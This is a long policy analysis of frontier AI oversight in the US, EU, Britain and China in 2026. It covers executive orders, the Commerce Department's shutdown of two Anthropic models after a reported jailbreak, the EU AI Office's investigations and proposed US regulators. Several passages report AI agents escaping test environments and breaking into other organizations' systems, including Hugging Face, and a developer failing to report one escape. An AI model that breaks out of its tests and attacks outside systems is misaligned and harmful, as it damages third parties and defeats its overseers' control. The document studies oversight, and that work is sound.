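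The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the May draft as mandatory, but the leaked text does not support that. The lobbying shortened the review but changed little else. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document.

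The shorter window did affect government testers. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, testers would have six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. The shorter window would also give them less time to find problems, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

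The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for review. The NSA director, who applies the threshold, also has no legal independence, because the agency is part of the Defense Department and a president can replace the director at any time.

Opinions differed on how much the order changed. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), called it a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. CSIS expected little practical difference, because the major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), said the order aimed to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and maintain American leadership.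 LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reported that a spokeswoman called the order "common-sense".

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives the sequence:

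1. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
2. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent.
3. On Friday 12 June, within about a day, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees.
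4. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone.

Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

The June review order left Commerce free to use its existing export powers. The disclaimer in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only the section on voluntary review, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for exports of sensitive technology. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the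 United States has exported it to that person's country. The government's theory was that letting a foreigner use the model also counted as an export.

That last step is the weak one. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites points out that when a foreigner types a question into a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. The user receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. A defender of the order could reply that the answer itself may be the dangerous technology if it contains a working method for breaking into a power company. But that argument better supports restricting certain answers than restricting the whole model.

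Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could rely on. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review of agency action. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The government offered the public almost no evidence. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Outsiders have not been able to establish exactly what Amazon's researchers found, whether anyone else confirmed it, or how much chance Anthropic had to respond. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so its interests are unclear.

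Officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the jailbreak worked as described, foreign hackers could have used two of the most capable models in the world to attack American systems, and every day of delay would have helped them. The voluntary review applied only to unreleased models, and no other law gave officials a clear way to demand a repair. Rasser, who criticizes the order, blames the lack of any trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

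Other developers were soon affected. By late June OpenAI was waiting for government approval of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI released it on 9 July after working closely with officials, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. A company could legally decline such a review, but after 12 June it had to consider that Commerce might then restrict its model. Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become mandatory in practice. Within weeks it largely had, though the pressure came from a 2018 law rather than the order he had tried to stop.

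### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered.

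Critics on the left and right objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary than Biden's approach, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to do the work instead of the "national security apparatus". Developers of open-source models also had a commercial complaint because they were largely left out of the preview while their biggest competitors had read the rules, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

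The June order requires a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and that secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published the test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what the agency worries about. The order does not say that the rest of the framework should be secret, and these reasons hardly apply to rules about how long a review lasts or how officials choose the partners who get early access.

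Secret procedures also leave officials free to change their minds, because they have made no public commitments that would help them resist pressure. They could approve one company's model and delay another's, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether both had met the same standard.

### The September accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

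Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord at the White House on Tuesday 29 September 2026. Many reports carry the next day's date because the text came out that evening. The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised four layers of control:

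- Each company will monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

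The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers lets an outsider stop a release, and the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. Some of the companies were already taking some of the four steps or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law.

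The accord had a mixed reception. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who did not, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a colleague there, doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the hacking incidents. Companies do sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though it can reverse that decision at any time.

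Trump gave the race with China as his reason for not going further. On the day of the signing, he said the contest would have no "second place" and that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. He also mentioned a board of about ten people to watch over the industry.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he had ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, and to deal with companies and the public. It has no authority from Congress, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials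 to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that had legal protection from the White House for 90 years.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei signed the accord while his company, Anthropic, was fighting the administration in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

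Elected officials and the commanders under them answer for military operations, so the government has a serious argument against letting a supplier decide which lawful missions to support. A developer can also change how its model behaves after selling access to it. An army that relies on the model would be exposed if the developer altered or withdrew it during a war.

But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else. A supply-chain designation goes further, because it also puts pressure on the company's other customers. Congress wrote the laws behind such designations mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging American equipment, and Anthropic is an American company that had stated its conditions openly.

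The Pentagon had made the designations under two separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the dispute in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

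The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier can pose a genuine risk even if officials also want to punish it for what it said. The California court gave weight to the officials' motive, while the appeals court largely accepted the government's judgment of the risk, as courts often do when national security is at stake. The practical result favors the Pentagon over Anthropic, because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation.

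For a few months, Anthropic was the only party in a position to refuse the Pentagon certain uses of its models, and the government treated that refusal as a security threat. Anthropic was not acting as an independent overseer, since it is a private company that set conditions on its own product and had no public mandate.

### Control by the executive

Security arguments loosened oversight in May 2026 and tightened it in June. Even a voluntary review seemed too burdensome in May, when officials were worried about China overtaking American developers. In June, they were worried about foreigners misusing an American model and were willing to shut it down worldwide within a day. Framing AI as a race therefore does not always weaken control of it. In both months, though, the president or his appointees made the decision, and no independent body examined the evidence first.

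The administration can defend this arrangement. Voters elected Trump after he promised to repeal Biden's order, and they can hold his party responsible for the results. Executive control is also flexible. Officials restored access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, while a licensing law written in a panic might have lasted for decades. The June order gives several departments a role on the ground that advanced AI raises new security problems no single agency can handle.

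*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president has taken control of frontier releases without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the June order as a step forward, but warned that vague criteria could allow "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". His comment appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

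It is uncertain whether the shutdown was retaliation. The timing and Michael's insults suggest it might have been, but the complaint came from Amazon, and OpenAI also had to wait for approval despite being on much better terms with the White House. A published finding from Commerce would have helped settle the question.

This kind of control also changes developers' incentives. If a regulator applies fixed standards, a company can get its model approved by meeting them, but if the president decides, the company may do better to call him, as opponents of the May draft did. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its largest individual donations in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million that year, according to The Straits Times. No public evidence connects that money to a particular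 decision about a model. But the government has not published the standards it applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI cannot easily show that it got its approval on the merits.

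## The same pressure in the European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has a law on frontier models, the AI Act of 2024, while the US Congress has passed none. Britain has a respected testing institute without legal powers, and China has regulators that can keep a product off the market but answer to the ruling party. All three governments fear falling behind in AI.

### What the AI Act leaves out

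The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the official explanation that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law suits military AI better. The same recital extends the exclusion to civilian products that an army or intelligence agency uses for its own purposes.

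A company that sells a chatbot to the public must follow the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not apply to the French army's use of the same chatbot to choose targets. A European defence minister therefore has no need to override anyone, whereas Pete Hegseth had to sign a finding before the Gulf oil operations could be exempted from the Endangered Species Act. The AI Act's exemption covers only systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government cannot put a frontier model on the public market, free of the Act's duties, by calling it strategically important.

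Negotiators added this wording in the last stage of their talks, according to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law. The analysis argues that the wording contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that a security purpose does not by itself take a phone company's handling of customer data outside EU law. The court could still narrow the exclusion in the same way.

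### The AI Office

The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Legally it is a function of the European Commission, and the Act's references to the office mean the Commission. Unlike the European Central Bank, the office has no members with fixed terms, no income of its own and no protection from instructions by its superiors. A commissioner who disliked one of the office's decisions could overrule its staff or move its director to another job.

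The Commission has some protection from national governments, because the treaties forbid them from giving commissioners instructions. A French minister who wanted leniency for a French developer could lobby the Commission but not command it. The greater risk is a conflict inside the Commission, which oversees AI but also promotes European AI and plans to help pay for large AI computing centers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, is responsible for both oversight and promotion. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise both regulated and promoted nuclear power until 1975.

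Since 2 August 2026 the office has had real enforcement powers, described in Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and in Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*:

- It can demand information from developers and test their models.
- It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks.
- It can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
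- It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers do not need the office's permission to release a model, so a model goes on sale unless the office acts. The office's size therefore matters a great deal. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the office "political backing, resources, and technical expertise". A more independent regulator would need less political backing.

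### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Most of the postponed duties concern "high-risk" uses of AI, in which a bad decision could seriously harm someone's safety or rights.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
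| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives mainly practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and going ahead would have raised costs. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) adds a broader aim, placing the amendment in an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former ECB president, which warned that too much regulation can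 put European companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs.

This argument resembles race framing, but it is about markets rather than national security. It is also not specific to AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming and chemicals. There was also a practical reason to postpone the duties, since companies cannot easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. But lawmakers who cared less about competitiveness might have chosen a shorter delay.

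The AI Act is an ordinary EU law, so a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can change it. The Omnibus amending it took less than eight months from proposal to law and came into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. By contrast, adding two uncontroversial sentences to the treaty that protects the ECB took about two years.

However, they left the rules for frontier models unchanged and widened the AI Office's authority over products built on those models. In the United States, race framing was used mainly against oversight of frontier models. The difference probably arises because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European companies.

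### The planned investigations

The office's first serious cases concern AI agents that got out of control during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

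*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing their replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Two provisions do this:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.
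- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which focuses on when a product reaches the market. The Commission replies that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

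*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these positions. On its reading, the Act applies once a company starts using a model in its own operations, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. Testing before that point is arguably exempt. A company that used an unreleased model to write its commercial software would therefore not be exempt, but one still testing the model probably would be.

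The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells, because the duty to manage risk then covers the model's development too. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI, which found in its own technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš thinks the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to tests in real-world conditions, and this test reached Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI could answer that it meant the test to stay inside a sealed environment.

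*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape, in May.

If the Commission opens these cases, it will show that it is willing to confront two powerful American companies, and perhaps their government. The cases will be weaker evidence that it can resist race pressure, because penalizing an American developer does not slow Europe's own developers. Investigating Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a harder test of that resistance.

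### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of its science department. Parliament never passed a law to establish it, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it without a vote. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, and set up a team with the interior ministry on criminal uses of AI. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

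The institute's main job is still to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It does this by agreement with developers, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse access to the next model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

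It still publishes alarming results. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access. OpenAI had released the newer model about two weeks earlier. The finding supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as a "Critical" cyber risk, so we cannot tell from it whether the institute would publish a result that a developer disputed.

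Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. Race pressure in Britain thus came less from fear of China than from the wish to keep American companies and officials friendly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far rules should go.

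The agent break-ins pushed British ministers toward regulation. On 12 October they announced security measures, including changes to the law (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Soon afterwards they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion.

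The clause would end the reliance on voluntary access but would not make the institute independent, because the power would belong to the government. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's AI rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a legal right to examine models and of a power to stop a dangerous one.

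### China's regulators

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by the country's leader, Xi Jinping. The ministries for industry, science and public security share the work and answer to the cabinet, which the party also controls. None of these bodies could refuse the party leadership, so the leadership could change a decision without using any of the five routes of override.

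But they can refuse companies. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that might influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns whether the model's answers are politically acceptable. The rules do not cover models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public, a gap much like the one European lawyers are debating.

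Competition also affected China's rules on generative AI. The draft of April 2023 required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and directed regulators to encourage innovation.

In 2026 Chinese official statements put more weight on safety. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China may not follow through, since the cabinet planned a general AI law in 2023 and then dropped it from its 2025 program.

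The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calling this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

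The delay to Baidu's chatbot is evidence against the claim, common among American opponents of regulation, that China would race without limits. The Qiushi essay suggests that Chinese leaders are not indifferent to losing control of AI, because the party would not let its main journal publish such a warning if it considered the idea foolish.

Neither the rules nor the essay shows that China would slow down to avoid that danger. The best-known delays were over what chatbots might say rather than how capable they were. An essay on global governance may also be partly diplomacy, aimed at countries that want China to help write international rules.

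Outsiders would also have trouble seeing any Chinese restraint. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not of those it has rejected. If China quietly held back a dangerous AI system, the US government might never know, and in the race model, a rival has no reason to become more careful in response to caution it can't see.

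## How the proposed US overseers would fare against an override

By December 2026, American politicians, officials and researchers had made at least five detailed proposals for a body that could stop the release of a frontier model. Congress had passed none of them. The proposals differ over who should test models and who should write the standards, but nearly all leave the final decision to an official the president can dismiss.

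### Trump, Thune and the Senate talks

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz's *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (2026). He also wanted a light touch and said he thought the country was in a race with China.

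Thune was already negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senate aides described its terms to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the tests.

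Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board, but he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). After *Slaughter*, Congress could probably give such a board binding powers or protect its members from dismissal, but not both.

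### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a different kind of body in July, modeled on the private organization that regulates US brokers. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. Industry would fund the body, and a board of independent technical experts would review the models.

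Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal said the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and officials had not decided how to fund it or what tests it would run. In September the law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote that the body would report to a Treasury official. The difference hardly matters for an override, because the president can dismiss either supervisor.

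The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out the same week, and officials sped up their work on clearer rules for American developers. Competition with China thus helped the case for a regulator, at least briefly. David Sacks drew the opposite lesson, saying America was "tying itself in knots" by requiring government approval.

Hassabis and the Treasury left open who could dismiss the body's members. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in that detail and many others:

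- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove one of them.
- Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy, within limits set by Congress.
- A model would have to pass the body's safety tests before its developer released it or used it internally. Staff would also audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them.
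- A supervising agency, built around CAISI in the Commerce Department, would approve the body's rules and budget. It could veto new board members, and it would hear appeals.

Thomas includes no national-security waiver.

### Three bills that rely on the Commerce Department

Three bills in Congress would instead create a public regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

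| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | How the government stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Private verification organizations | It can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Private verification organizations | It withholds the approval that every advanced model needs |
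| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private evaluators. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating the post in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July version would have overridden some state laws, but the revised one leaves stronger state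 laws in force. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so they would not have to rely on a company's own account of its tests. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

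All three bills would give the regulator little protection from the president. He can dismiss a commerce secretary at any time, and an office in the Commerce Department would normally depend on Congress for its funding. Hashim and colleagues mention no national-security waiver in any of the bills, but a president would have little need for one because he can give the secretary orders.

Anthropic also circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

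### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act got no further than a House committee. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

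Democrats will then control Congress, which makes hearings and votes more likely. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law before 2029 therefore needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter.

In the meantime, the White House is relying on the voluntary accord. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

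### A refusal and a three-month deadline

Suppose Congress has enacted one of these designs and the law is fully in force. A developer submits a new model, and tests show it can guide an untrained person through most steps of making a dangerous virus. The overseer blocks the release until the developer fixes the problem, which will take five months. The president then announces that a Chinese model will be ahead within three months. He bases this on intelligence the overseer has not seen, and he wants the American model released now.

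The table applies the five routes of override to this case. It uses Thomas's version of the FINRA-style body and assumes that a federal official would make the decision under the Senate draft.

| Route | FINRA-style body | Senate draft | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the people | Blocked, since only the board can remove its members | Easy | Easy for the secretary, though the private evaluators stay | Easy, and Commerce can also reassign the evaluators |
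| Changing the law | Needs Congress | Needs Congress | Needs Congress | Needs Congress |
| Going round the body | The developer appeals to the supervising agency | Unnecessary | The government turns to a more lenient evaluator | Unnecessary |
| Using an exemption | None in Thomas's design | No published terms | None reported | None reported |
| Withholding information, money or a quorum | The government withdraws security clearances or rejects the budget | The government leaves the testers short of staff | Commerce delays its review or ignores the findings | Commerce leaves the evaluators short of staff |

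Under the three Commerce bills, the president would have little need to override anyone, because a secretary who had blocked a model could unblock it the same day at the president's request. If the secretary refused, the president could appoint someone else. The MONITOR Act would leave a slightly better record than the SAFE AI Act, because it requires an official to approve the release, while the SAFE AI Act only requires the secretary to lift a block. A court might not help in either case. The developer would have no reason to sue over a release it wanted, and anyone else would first have to show that the release harmed them.

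Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which began with the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. A statute would at least add written standards and procedures, so a company the White House disliked could argue that the secretary had broken them.

The SAFE AI Act is weaker than it looks because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, the delayed measures would begin in September 2028, four months before Trump's term ends. In a crisis before then, the secretary could halt a model, but the government would have no evaluators inside the companies to supply evidence for the decision.

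Thomas's body would do better, though it would probably still lose. The president could not act directly against the board, but the developer could appeal to the board and then to the supervising agency, whose head works for the president and could reverse the refusal within weeks. Thomas says that independence under this model comes from the board, not the supervisor, but this holds only for the board's members, since the agency can reverse their decisions.

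The reversal would at least be harder to hide. Someone would have to rule against the staff's findings in a formal appeal, and board members could object in public without losing their seats. Rival developers that had passed the same tests might also sue. In practice, the appeal would work much like the override clauses for central banks, which let the government overrule the bank but make the government take responsibility for the decision.

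However, this depends on what the public is allowed to know. A finding about how to make a virus would almost certainly be classified. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national-security asset, while tests of frontier models soon will. If both the finding and the reversal were secret, the board's members could keep their seats and still be unable to explain publicly why they had objected. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to announce every reversal, even when the evidence stays secret.

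The government could also weaken the body less visibly, by withdrawing its testers' security clearances. Thomas considers clearances essential for sensitive cyber and biological tests, and the executive branch decides who holds one. If the testers lost theirs, the board would keep all its legal protection but could no longer examine the models that matter most. The government could veto every new board member too, but this would take years to have much effect because terms are staggered.

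The most durable protections in these bills lie outside the federal executive. All three Commerce bills leave states free to adopt stronger rules, and a president cannot dismiss a state regulator. The Senate draft would remove this protection. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also survive a presidential order, because victims could still sue the developer. A company that feared lawsuits might hold back a model even after the secretary had cleared it. But the rule covers unintended model behavior, such as breaking into another company's systems, so it might not apply here, where the danger is a person deliberately using the model to make a virus.

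### Private or public

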